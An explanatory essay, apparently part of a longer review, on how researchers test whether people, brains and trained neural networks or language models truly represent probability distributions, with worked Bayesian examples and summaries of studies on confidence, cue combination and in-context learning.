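Suppose a person's posterior for the tilt of the stripes is a bell curve with SD s, a correct answer earns 1 point, and opting out earns 0.75. The person should opt out when neither answer has a 75% chance of being right, which happens when the arrow is within 0.67 × s of the most probable tilt. If the person opts out within 2° for clear gratings and 5.4° for faint ones, the experimenter can infer SDs of about 3° and 8°.

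The second task has no opt-out, and a correct "clockwise" pays double. The person should now say "clockwise" whenever its probability is above one third, so the cut-off moves 0.43 × s to the counterclockwise side. The person practises this task with clear gratings only, for which the best shift is 1.3°. When the faint gratings return, a person who uses probability is predicted to shift the cut-off by 3.4°. A person who had only learned the response for clear gratings would keep the 1.3° shift.

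Because the prediction uses the SD implied by the person's own opt-outs, it allows for mistaken beliefs. If someone's opt-outs imply an SD of 6° for faint gratings when it is really 8°, the prediction uses 6° and gives a shift of 2.6°. Almost any behaviour on one task fits some Bayesian model, a problem called model indeterminacy. The test gets around this by using the first task to fix the model and the second to check its prediction.

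But a person could also pass this test with a shortcut. Both distances are proportional to s, so the best shift is always 64% of the distance at which the person would have opted out. Someone could learn this ratio with clear gratings and apply it to faint ones. Lippl and colleagues therefore want evidence that the same distribution is used in many tasks, especially tasks where probability theory predicts an answer that would otherwise seem arbitrary.

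### Averages that depend on uncertainty

The main computation they accept as a test is marginalisation, which means averaging a quantity over all possible states, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a car is 60 metres away and is equally likely to be travelling at 10 or 30 metres per second. It would arrive in 6 or 2 seconds, so the average arrival time is 4 seconds, whereas a car travelling at the average speed of 20 would arrive in 3. If the possible speeds were 15 and 25, the average time would be 3.2 seconds. The average speed is the same in both cases, so the average times differ only because the speed is more uncertain in the first.

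Lippl and colleagues give formulas for a normally distributed variable x with mean m and SD s. If a person has to estimate x² and the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best answer is the average of x². Since the variance of x is the average of x² minus m², this average is

m² + s²

For the exponential function, exp(x), the average is

exp(m + s²/2)

The second formula holds because multiplying a bell curve by exp(x) gives another bell curve, shifted to the right by s² and scaled by exp(m + s²/2). The average of exp(x) is higher than exp(m) because the exponential gets steeper as x increases, so values of x above m raise the average more than values below m lower it.

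The other computation they accept is a change of variables, which turns a distribution over one quantity into a distribution over a function of it. Suppose that people are rewarded only for landing very close to the true value of exp(x). The best answer is then the most probable value, or mode, which is

exp(m − s²)

The mode moves down as the uncertainty grows because the exponential stretches the upper part of the scale. A short interval around x = 3 becomes about 2.7 times as wide as an equally short interval around x = 2, so its probability is spread more thinly. The probability density of y = exp(x) is the density of x at ln y, divided by y. If u = ln y, the logarithm of this density is −(u − m)²/(2s²) − u plus a constant, so the mode is at u = m − s².

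With m = 2, the formulas give:

| Best answer | x known exactly | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x² | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Average of exp(x) | 7.39 | 8.37 | 12.18 |
| Most probable exp(x) | 7.39 | 5.75 | 2.72 |

A person could learn the two functions while x is clear, as in the first column, and then face a blurred x. Someone who keeps applying what they learned to their best guess about x will answer 4 and 7.39 however blurred x is. When s is 1, someone who averages over a distribution of possible x values should instead put exp(x) 65% above 7.39 if the penalty is the squared error, and 63% below 7.39 if only near-exact answers count.

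The practice trials do not have to be perfectly clear. If s was 0.5 in practice, the learned answers already include some uncertainty, so the prediction is about how much they change. When s rises to 1, the estimate of x² should rise by 0.75, and the estimate of exp(x) should rise by 45%.

Some combinations of function and payoff make the test useless because a person who ignores uncertainty would still score perfectly. The average of 3x + 1 is 3m + 1 at any level of uncertainty, so Lippl and colleagues exclude linear functions of a normal variable. If the penalty is the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer is the median, and the median of exp(x) is exp(m) whatever s is.

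The uncertainty also has to vary. If s is always 1, someone who has learned from feedback to answer m² + 1 may be averaging x² over a distribution or may have learned the function m² + 1. Lippl and colleagues say that when s is fixed, one can describe any pattern of responses to m as the average of some function. This is slightly too strong, because averaging over a bell curve always smooths, so a response that jumps at some value of m could not be such an average. But people usually learn smooth responses, and with s fixed these would not seriously test the theory.

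### Why combining cues does not count

Lippl and colleagues do not accept MAP estimation or cue combination as tests, although both are probabilistic computations, because a system that adds up penalties makes the same predictions, even for a new combination of cues.

Imagine a pointer on a scale of speeds, attached by a spring to the usual speed of 50 km/h. A second spring pulls it towards the speed a car appears to have, and a third pulls it towards the speed it sounds as if it has. In practice with one cue at a time, a learner finds that the spring for sight should be as stiff as the one for the usual speed, and that the spring for sound should be a quarter as stiff. Then a car appears that looks as if it is doing 60 and sounds as if it is doing 70. With all three springs attached, the pointer comes to rest at

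(50 + 60 + 0.25 × 70) ÷ 2.25 = 56.7 km/h

Balancing forces gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the prior and sight have equal variances and sound has four times that variance. The learner responds correctly the first time it meets sight and sound together, even though it has only balanced forces. The two accounts agree for any combination of Gaussian cues, because one can rewrite each Gaussian as a penalty, just as one can rewrite a penalty on effort as a prior.

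This is their objection to Sato and Kording's experiment, in which people immediately changed how they weighted a familiar cue under a new prior. The prior and likelihood were normal and the loss was squared error, so the best answer was the mean of a normal posterior, which is also its mode, the MAP estimate. The result still counts against a look-up table, but it doesn't show whether people represent probabilities or add penalties.

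An unequal penalty could fix the test. In problem (a), a blurred cue with the wide prior and a sharp cue with the narrow prior both lead to an estimate of 1 cm, but with posterior SDs of about 1.8 and 0.9 cm. Suppose that each centimetre too far to the right is penalised three times as heavily as each centimetre too far to the left. The best estimate is then the 25th percentile of the posterior, which is 0.67 SDs below the mean. This is −0.2 cm for the blurred cue and 0.4 cm for the sharp one.

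The spring model does not predict this difference. Making every spring ten times stiffer leaves the pointer in the same place, so the learner can learn the springs' relative stiffness from the original task but not the width of the posterior. The experimenter also needs that width, and would have to measure it in another task, such as one in which people can opt out.

### Could a rule of thumb learn the formulas?

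A person could estimate x² exactly right by following the rule "add the square of the blur", and could learn that rule from feedback after practice at several levels of blur. The test doesn't include that practice, but a person might still guess the rule or already know it from elsewhere. The rule fails for estimating eˣ, where with m = 2 and s = 1 it gives 8.39 instead of 12.18.

A more versatile rule is to imagine two cases, one SD below the best guess and one SD above it, and to average the two outcomes. Here is how it does when m = 2, with a third function that pays one coin if x is above 2.5 and nothing otherwise:

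| Quantity to average | Exact, s = 1 | Two cases, s = 1 | Exact, s = 2 | Two cases, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| exp(x) | 12.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 | 27.8 |
| One coin if x is above 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The two-case rule is perfect for squares, close for the exponential when the uncertainty is moderate, and poor for the coin. Imagining five cases, or twenty, and giving the less probable ones less weight could improve it, but each improvement makes it more like averaging over a distribution. The improved rule is probabilistic by the broad standard, which requires only that a process approximate probabilistic inference. It may still fail Xue and Rahnev's strict standard, since imagining cases and averaging them does not require Bayes' rule.

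Agreement across many functions is evidence of a real distribution because each new function rules out shortcuts that worked for the earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with a real distribution passes each test with probability 0.8, and a collection of unrelated shortcuts passes each with probability 0.3. Five passes then favour the distribution by about 135 to 1. Five passes on similar functions would be much weaker evidence. If a person behaved as if s were 1 for squares, 2 for exponentials and 0.5 for coins, that would be evidence against a single underlying distribution, even though each answer on its own fits some distribution.

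Lippl and colleagues treat passing as a matter of degree. The more functions a system handles, the stronger the case that its representation is probabilistic, but it can pass without handling every function or matching the formulas exactly.

How well a system handles different functions could also be evidence of how it stores its distribution. One proposal for the brain, called a distributed distributional code, is that neurons store the averages of a fixed set of functions. Suppose the set contains only x and x². For m = 2 and s = 1, the stored averages are 2 and 5, so the average of 3x² + 2x is 3 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 19. The system could only approximate the average of exp(x), because no weighted sum of x and x² equals exp(x) everywhere. Such a system should transfer well to functions it can build from its set and badly to others. Another proposal is that neural activity represents random samples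 from the posterior. A sampling system could average any function by applying it to each sample, but Lippl and colleagues know of no work showing that brains do this.

### Uncertainty from different sources

Probabilistic transfer depends on a person representing uncertainty, but a person who seems to do so may be representing only a cause of uncertainty, such as darkness. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass on a dark night may be unsure of its speed, or may have learned to distrust estimates of speed in the dark. The same problem arises with brain recordings. If an experiment makes gratings harder to judge only by lowering their contrast, neurons that represent contrast will appear to represent uncertainty.

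Lippl and colleagues suggest checking for source invariance, which means that equal uncertainty produces the same response, whatever caused it. For example, a low-contrast grating without visual noise and a high-contrast grating with noise might both leave an observer uncertain about the tilt with an SD of 6°, while a high-contrast grating without noise leaves an SD of 2°. Neurons that represent uncertainty should respond alike to the first two gratings, whereas neurons that represent contrast should respond alike to the two high-contrast ones.

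To test this with real recordings, a researcher could train a program to predict people's error rates from neural activity while only the contrast varies, and then test it in a darkened room. If the neurons represent uncertainty, the program should still predict the error rates. Neurons that represent uncertainty about tilt should also not respond when the grating's colour becomes hard to judge. If they do, they might only indicate general uncertainty.

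Source invariance would save a person a lot of learning. Without it, a person facing four levels of rain and four of darkness would have to learn 16 responses for each new task. A single measure of uncertainty would let them learn how that measure affects the task and apply this to every combination of rain and darkness. Lippl and colleagues accept that real neurons may represent uncertainty together with some information about its source, so source invariance is also a matter of degree.

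They discuss three studies of the visual cortex, none of which meets the whole standard. Van Bergen and colleagues (2015) decoded people's uncertainty from activity there and found that people seemed to take it into account when they responded. Walker and colleagues (2020) decoded uncertainty about tilt from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, and their estimate predicted the animals' behaviour. Both studies held the external cause of uncertainty constant, so any remaining variation in uncertainty had to come from inside the brain.

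Holding the contrast on the screen fixed is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough, because an animal's estimate of the contrast can still vary from trial to trial. The neurons might represent that estimate, and a later brain area might compute the uncertainty from it.

Hénaff and colleagues (2020) came closer to showing source invariance. Also studying the primary visual cortex of monkeys, they found that the size of the fluctuations in a neuron's responsiveness reflected several sources of visual uncertainty. But the study included no behaviour, so it could not show whether the animals used this signal. Lippl and colleagues review other experiments that tie a signal to behaviour, but none that also ties that signal to several sources of uncertainty.

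People may not treat uncertainty from all sources alike. Lippl and colleagues cite *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* as evidence that the brain may represent uncertainty from its own noise more accurately than uncertainty from the outside world. This would fit the finding that people judge their own pointing errors well but trust scattered dots too much.

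### One distribution over faces, two tasks

An older experiment met many of the requirements for a test of probabilistic transfer. In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) studied how probable ten people considered different faces. They built the faces from three-dimensional scans and varied them along two dimensions of shape. Participants picked the more familiar of two faces in one task and the odd one out of three in the other.

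Houlsby and colleagues assumed that each person has a distribution over the map, with high probability for the types of face they expect to meet. In the familiarity task, a Bayesian chooses the face with the higher probability, apart from some noise.

The odd-one-out task uses the distribution less obviously. The Bayesian considers three hypotheses. In each, two of the pictures are noisy views of one face and the third shows a different face. Suppose the three pictures are equally far apart on the map, as they were on 90% of trials. The support for each hypothesis is then roughly the probability of the odd face times the probability of a face midway between the other two. Say faces 1 and 2 are common types, each with a probability of 4 in arbitrary units, and face 3 is a rare type, with a probability of 1. The midpoint between 1 and 2 also has a probability of 4, and the other two midpoints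 each have a probability of 2.

| Odd one out | Probability of that face | Probability of the midpoint of the others | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Face 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Face 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The Bayesian picks one of the common faces as the odd one out, because two different people are more likely to look alike in a crowded part of the map. A person who simply picked the rarest face would choose differently.

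Houlsby and colleagues inferred the distribution that best explained each person's choices, separately for each task. The distributions differed greatly between people, and many had more than one peak. But the two distributions from the same person were significantly more alike than distributions from different people. This similarity was greater in people who answered repeated trials more consistently (a correlation of 0.69), so some of the remaining differences between a person's two distributions probably came from random responding.

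The distribution from either task predicted choices in the other better than chance. For odd-one-out choices, the distribution from the familiarity task did as well as the one from the odd-one-out task itself (p = 0.84). A standard machine-learning classifier, which learned to map pictures straight to choices, did no better even when trained on the odd-one-out task. It could not predict choices across tasks because it contained nothing the tasks had in common.

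The predictions also depended on the detailed shape of the distributions. They became significantly worse when Houlsby and colleagues replaced each distribution with a single bell-shaped one that had the same mean and spread. Rules that always picked the most familiar or the least familiar face as the odd one out also did worse than the original model.

These results are difficult to explain with two unrelated habits, but they do not fully meet the standard of Lippl and colleagues, because the second task did not introduce new levels of uncertainty, for instance by blurring the pictures. Seeing many faces of a certain type might also make that type feel familiar and improve people's ability to tell such faces apart. A map of past exposure, rather than of probabilities, could then guide both tasks. Blurring the pictures would help distinguish these explanations, because the Bayesian model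 predicts how far people should then treat similar faces as one person.

Predicting behaviour in a new task from behaviour in an old one does not require a probability distribution. Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, asked people what they saw in images made of random visual features from a neural network. From the answers, the researchers inferred which features people associated with which concepts, and could use these associations to predict behaviour in a new task. The associations capture what someone thinks an object looks like, not how probable they think each version of it is.

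The faces result also contrasts with the experiment by Chambers and colleagues, in which the prior that people learned while pointing seemed broader when they had to compare targets. People may learn a distribution that they can use for many purposes from a lifetime of seeing faces, but not from a few hundred trials of pointing.

### Sixty-four conditions

Xue and Rahnev propose varying one simple task so widely that the candidate models no longer make the same predictions. In their example, people judge the tilt of a grating under every combination of four priors, four payoff schemes and four contrasts, which makes 64 conditions. They argue that using such a simple task also keeps the number of plausible models small. They report no data from this design.

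In problem (b), suppose that A is 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as probable as B and pays 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as much. A Bayesian's cut-off depends on the product of the two ratios. The 16 combinations give only seven different products, from 1 to 64, so a researcher would expect a Bayesian to use only seven different cut-offs at each contrast. A person with one habit for priors and another for payoffs could easily use more.

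The researcher can also compare shifts in the cut-off across contrasts. If the contrasts produce noise SDs of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, each doubling of the product should move the cut-off by 0.09, 0.35, 0.78 and 1.39 respectively under Bayes' rule. The rule that makes the shift proportional to the SD would give 0.17, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.69 instead. With a product of 64 and a noise SD of 2, the best cut-off is −8.3, so an ideal observer would almost never choose B and the researcher could not measure the cut-off. A real experiment would therefore need less extreme ratios.

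The design, as Xue and Rahnev describe it, compares models and does not test transfer, so people could in principle practise all 64 conditions. An experimenter could combine the two approaches by giving feedback in a few conditions and predicting behaviour in the rest. Even then, a person who calculated only the cut-off could make the same choices in every condition as one who calculated the posterior, so the experimenter would have to ask for another response besides the choice to tell them apart.

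### Does confidence follow the posterior?

Xue and Rahnev consider confidence ratings especially promising because experimenters often ask people, explicitly or implicitly, to report a probability. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people's confidence depends on the posterior probability that their choice is correct. Two situations with the same posterior should therefore receive the same rating, even if the stimulus is clear in one and noisy in the other.

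In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) had 11 people sort tilted shapes into two categories and rate their confidence on a four-point scale. In one task, shapes in one category leaned 4° to the left on average and shapes in the other leaned 4° to the right, both with an SD of 5°. If the visual noise has an SD of 2°, a reading of 3° to the right gives the right-leaning category a probability of 70%. If the noise has an SD of 8°, the reading has to be 9.2° to the right to give the same probability, so a Bayesian would be equally confident in both cases.

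In the other task, both categories were centred on horizontal, one with an SD of 3° and the other with an SD of 12°. The best strategy is to choose the narrow category when the reading is within a certain limit of horizontal, and this limit widens as the noise increases. It is 5.9° for a noise SD of 2°, 7.4° for 4°, and 10.9° for 8°.

The training resembled what Lippl and colleagues recommend. Participants learned the categories with feedback on only very clear stimuli. The test used stimuli at six lower levels of clarity, and participants saw only their percentage correct at the end of each block, so they could not learn from individual trials how to respond to an unclear shape.

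Adler and Ma scored models by how well each predicted responses left out of the fitting, and they treat a difference of more than 5 points as very strong evidence. A Bayesian model scored 2,265 points higher than a model that ignored uncertainty, so people took account of how unclear the shapes were. But two simpler rules scored higher than an improved Bayesian model with noise in its calculation. The rule whose boundaries shifted linearly with the noise SD led by 1,398 points, and the one that used a quadratic curve led by 1,167.

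The simple rules can give almost the same answers as Bayes' rule. In the second task, a straight line through the best limits for noise SDs of 2° and 8° gives a limit of 7.5° for an SD of 4°, and the exact value is 7.4°. This is why Adler and Ma needed confidence ratings as well as choices, and several levels of noise.

When Adler and Ma let the Bayesian observer be wrong about its own visual noise, the quadratic rule's lead shrank to 362 points, which is still large, so mistaken beliefs explain only part of the result. The evidence from choices alone was weaker. The straight-line rule won by 595 points in the first experiment, but its 117-point lead in a later experiment with only the second task was not reliable. Adler and Ma lean towards treating the rules as good descriptions that a more principled theory should match, rather than as what people calculate.

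The way people report their confidence may matter. According to Adler and Ma, *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) found that confidence looks more Bayesian when people give their choice and their confidence in separate responses. Adler and Ma also tested separate responses, and the straight-line rule still did better by 396 points.

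*Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020) describes an experiment in which people saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot, judged which cloud the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence. The Bayesian confidence hypothesis predicts equal confidence whether the posterior probabilities of the three options are 50%, 45% and 5% or 50%, 25% and 25%, because the best option has a 50% chance of being right in both cases. People's ratings suggest that they would be less confident in the first case, where the second-best option is much closer to the best.

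A model that bases confidence on the gap between the top two probabilities beat the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in all three experiments (13, 11 and 11 people), by 391, 541 and 100 points on the Akaike Information Criterion. The winning model still calculates a posterior by Bayes' rule and uses it to choose, so the result is evidence against a particular use of the posterior. None of the heuristics that Li and Ma tested, which skip the posterior, did better. The task was easier in one respect than Adler and Ma's, since the clouds stayed on the screen and everything was clearly visible.

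Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, tested whether people set their confidence by a probability or by the strength of the raw evidence. They give an example in which someone becomes highly confident when the evidence passes a cut-off of 1:

| Task | Odds of being right at a cut-off of 1 | Cut-off that keeps the odds at 2.7 to 1 |
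|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.6 to 1 | 2 |
| Medium | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| Easy | 7.4 to 1 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian who knows how hard each trial is should move the cut-off and keep the odds constant, while a person who goes by raw evidence should keep the cut-off constant and let the odds change. Xue and colleagues first analysed data from 20 people who had each made 2,800 judgements of tilt at three contrasts. They measured change as the difference between the hard and easy conditions divided by their sum. This measure would be 0 for no change and 0.6 for the changes in the table. On average, people's cut-offs changed by 0.09 and the log odds at those cut-offs changed by 0.44. Each of eight evidence-based models fitted better than the Bayesian model with matching assumptions, by an average of 2,122 points.

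Participants in the first experiment could see the contrast change but had not been told how hard each trial was. A Bayesian who could not tell the difficulty levels apart would also keep the cut-off fixed, so that experiment is not decisive. Xue and colleagues ran two more. In one they announced the difficulty of each trial, and in the other they kept it constant for 120 trials at a time. People still barely moved their cut-offs, and the evidence-based models again fit best.

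*Probability versus Evidence* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2026), a later conference abstract by the same researchers, extends the comparison to more options. In three experiments, people judged which of three to five clouds contained the most dots. The best model based confidence on the gap in raw evidence between the top two clouds, and it beat every rival by at least 61, 303 and 2,110 points in the three experiments. When all the clouds had more dots but the ratios between them stayed the same, people were more confident but no more accurate. All the models based on probabilities predicted that confidence would stay the same.

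Other studies have found that confidence fits a Bayesian account. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, modelled monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and could bet on their choices. Their Bayesian model predicted the monkeys' confidence and reproduced several known mismatches between confidence and accuracy. In *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference*, people's confidence rose with the log odds that a Bayesian model gave to their choices. This is weak evidence, because confidence based on raw evidence would usually rise too. The monkey model is stronger evidence, but its success depends on assuming that the observer has incomplete knowledge, which the strict Bayesian confidence hypothesis does not allow.

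People might also choose by one method and rate their confidence by another. Adler and Ma wanted to study people's own sense of confidence, so they did not reward accurate probabilities, and "very high" may never have meant a particular probability to their participants. Whiteley and Sahani's participants, by contrast, had to use their uncertainty to earn points, and Lippl and colleagues count those participants' near-optimal choices as evidence for marginalisation. Researchers could give the same people both tasks and infer their uncertainty once from their ratings and once from their opt-outs. They could then test which estimate better predicts how far people move their cut-offs when the payoffs change.

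## What do trained neural networks and language models do when the prior or the payoffs change?

A person may respond correctly to a new combination of prior and cue because of a lifetime of practice. This is easier to check in a small artificial neural network, because the researchers who train it know every example it was trained on and can keep a combination out of its training. They can also examine its internal activity afterwards. Large language models lose part of this advantage, because their training text probably contains many explanations of Bayes' rule and many worked problems.

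### Learning to weigh cues

Early work, from 2016 to 2023, used small networks that each learned one kind of problem. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2016) reports training networks on nine tasks from perception research, such as combining two cues or searching for a target. The input came from simulated neurons that fired randomly, but each responded most strongly to a particular position. A factor called the gain multiplied their activity, so a higher gain produced more spikes and made a cue more reliable. After each training trial, the network received the true position or category as feedback, but never a probability.

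Orhan and Ma trained a network on only 50 examples of cue combination. In each example, the two cues had the same gain, either 5 or 25, so they were equally reliable. Orhan and Ma then tested the network with one cue up to five times as strong as the other. The network gave more weight to the stronger cue, roughly as the optimal rule requires, and its typical error was 10.9% above the optimum.

The form of the input made this transfer easier. With a flat prior and enough spikes, the best estimate is close to the average of the positions indicated by the spikes. If the gains are 5 and 25, the weaker cue supplies a sixth of the spikes and so gets a sixth of the weight. A network that has learned to average spikes from equally reliable cues will therefore also handle unequal ones, without comparing their reliability. Orhan and Ma give two reasons for the success: the function the network must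 learn stays roughly the same under some changes of gain, and networks have built-in tendencies in how they respond outside their training range. They call the test a limited form of Bayesian transfer because only the reliability changed.

The networks also generalised well to six lower levels of clarity, after training only on very clear stimuli, in a task where the best boundary between two categories shifts with the noise. In a separate simulation of this task, Orhan and Ma gave networks the same sequence of trials as a monkey. Early in training, a rule whose boundary followed a quadratic curve best described both the monkey and the networks. Later, the best description was one whose boundary followed a straight line. A good fit to a heuristic may therefore reflect a stage of learning.

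### A prior built into the weights

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with a memory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden properties, drawn from a fixed prior. In a simple case, the network watches tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next toss. If every bias is equally probable, the best predicted probability of heads is

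(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

which is 0.8 after three heads in a row. Across the 14 tasks, the behaviour of the trained networks was almost indistinguishable from that of Bayes-optimal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the trained networks and the Bayesian agents kept in memory. A Bayesian agent observing coin flips needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained another network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's, then checked whether the translated state led to the same output. They could accurately translate the trained networks' states into Bayesian ones, but the reverse did not always work. They suspect that the trained networks stored unnecessary information, for instance by distinguishing heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, which a Bayesian agent treats alike.

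Comparing a network's internal states with Bayesian ones gives better evidence of what happens inside it than behaviour alone, but a match can mislead. In the gambling tasks, even untrained networks had states that resembled the Bayesian ones, probably because a large network ends up in a different state after each sequence of inputs.

The main experiments used the same prior for training and testing. Suppose the coins instead come from a mint that makes them nearly fair, with a prior that counts for as much as ten heads and ten tails. After three heads, the best prediction is 13/23, or 0.57. A network trained only with the uniform prior would still give 0.8, because nothing in its input indicates that the prior has changed.

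To correct its answer, it would have to use the following rule:

new posterior ∝ old posterior × (new prior ÷ old prior)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. The rule follows from Bayes' rule because the old posterior is proportional to the old prior times the likelihood. Dividing by the old prior leaves the likelihood, and multiplying by the new prior gives the new posterior. The rule works only if the likelihood hasn't changed and the old prior gave every state some probability.

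For example, suppose state A had a probability of 0.8 during training and has a probability of 0.2 now. The network receives a reading and gives A a probability of 0.9.

| State | Network's answer | New prior ÷ old prior | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reading favours A by 9 to 4, but under the new prior B is still more probable. An engineer who knows both priors can apply the correction to the network's output in one line of code. The network could make the correction itself only if its input included the new prior, or enough cases to infer it from, and its training had taught it how to use that information.

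The correction also needs a whole posterior, but many networks give only a single estimate. In problem (a), with a prior SD of 2 cm, a sharp cue at 5 cm and a blurred cue at 12.5 cm both lead to an estimate of 2.5 cm. If the prior SD rises to 6 cm, the estimates should become 4.5 cm and 8.7 cm respectively. The original estimate of 2.5 cm isn't enough to determine which new estimate is right.

A network may still contain information about uncertainty even if its original task required only an estimate. Orhan and Ma took the middle layer of a network that had learned to combine two cues into an estimate, froze it, and built it into a larger network that had to combine three. The new task required information about how reliable the combined estimate from the first two cues was, and the larger network performed almost optimally. The frozen layer had therefore kept most of the information about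 the width of the posterior. But the larger network had to be trained to use this information, so its success does not show that the original network could have used it without further training.

### When the training tasks are varied enough

A network does not always keep to the prior of its training examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning.

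Raventós and colleagues trained a network on a limited set of tasks, then tested it on new ones. Each task had eight hidden weights, drawn from the same bell curve in training and testing. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output equal to their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict each output.

For example, suppose the task has one hidden number, the slope of a line. The training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the true slope in the test is 0.5. Each example has an input of 1 and an output of 0.5.

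| Examples seen | Estimate if only 1 and −1 are possible | Estimate with a bell-curve prior (mean 0, SD 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Both columns follow from Bayes' rule. As evidence accumulates, someone who allows only the two training slopes becomes surer of the wrong one, while someone with the broad prior approaches the truth.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian whose prior includes only the training tasks, and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved away from this pattern. At 32,768 tasks, a network did about as well on new tasks as a Bayesian with the bell-curve prior, and much better than a Bayesian restricted to the training tasks.

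Raventós and colleagues located the change by giving networks more examples of each training task. Extra examples made networks trained on between about a thousand and 16,384 tasks more like the restricted Bayesian. They made networks trained on 32,768 or more tasks more like the Bayesian with the broad prior, even though training was supposed to minimise error on the training tasks and the restricted Bayesian has the lowest possible error on them. The threshold was lower in a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it rose roughly in proportion to the number of hidden numbers per task.

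The researchers tested whether blurred memory could explain this, since a network might be unable to store thousands of tasks precisely. They replaced each remembered task with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the real networks still did better.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means that the networks depart from the optimal answer for their training tasks. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that Bayes-optimality is defined by average performance over a particular distribution of tasks. The same networks are close to Bayes-optimal for the bell curve, so whether they count as Bayesian depends on which prior we attribute to them. This is the same model indeterminacy as before, and it arises here even though the networks' training history is completely known.

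The result is also a weaker test of transfer than it seems. The networks solved tasks they had not been trained on, but they behaved as if they had used the broad prior all along, rather than replacing one prior with another. If all the new slopes came from a narrow range around 3, such a network would still pull its early estimates towards 0.

### Priors stated in words

An experimenter can tell a language model what the prior is, much as Acerbi and colleagues showed it to people on a screen. The model then only has to combine that prior with the evidence.

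*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), an early study from when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, tested language models on a task with two urns. A wheel of fortune gave the prior probability of each urn. The model was told the colour of a ball drawn from one of them and had to estimate which urn it came from. *CogBench* varied both the division of the wheel and the mix of balls in the urns. The seven well-known models that it compared in detail all scored well, but they gave much more weight to the prior than to the colour of the ball.

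Suppose the wheel favours urn A by 3 to 1 and the ball favours urn B by 3 to 1. The two cancel, so the probability of A is 50%. A system with such a bias might use the full prior but only the square root of the likelihood ratio. It would then put the odds of A at 3/√3, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. Its answers would still move in the right direction whenever the wheel or balls changed.

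*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) used a similar problem from older experiments on people. A random procedure, such as rolling a die, selects one of two cages of coloured balls. The participant knows what each cage contains and how likely it is to be selected. They see a few balls drawn with replacement from the selected cage, then choose the cage they think is more likely. The experiments varied the prior, the contents of the cages and the number of balls.

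Suppose that cage A is two-thirds red, cage B is half red, and four of six balls drawn from one of them are red. The sample favours A by 1.4 to 1. If A had a one-in-three chance of being selected, its posterior probability is 41%, and B is the better choice. If A had a two-in-three chance, its posterior probability is 74%. A system that ignores the prior gives A 58% in both cases, so it wrongly chooses A in the first.

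Mu and colleagues measured efficiency, the chance of choosing the right cage divided by the best possible chance. People reached over 96%. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in an experiment that asked for a choice and 21.9% less efficient in one that asked for a probability. GPT-4 was about as good as people, GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% better, and o1 was close to 100% in a limited test. A system can make mistakes on cases near 50% and still have high efficiency, because those mistakes barely reduce its chance of choosing the right cage.

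### Reciting Bayes' rule and updating by it

The models' written answers to the cage problem suggest different reasons for their errors. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 generally recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made mistakes in the algebra. A model can therefore state the right rule and still give the wrong posterior. Conversely, the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained made near-perfect predictions but could not state any rule.

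Newer models are much better at carrying out the calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in invented worlds, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Each world had eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments, with randomly generated probabilities linking them. The model received the prior, all the probabilities and the results so far, and had to give a posterior over the eight classes and choose the next experiment. A Bayesian program worked on the same problems for comparison.

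Five open models answered without a reasoning mode, which would have let them write out intermediate steps first, and none updated accurately. After a few experiments, they gave the true class a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points below the Bayesian program's. The newer models often picked the right class as the most probable but gave it too much or too little probability.

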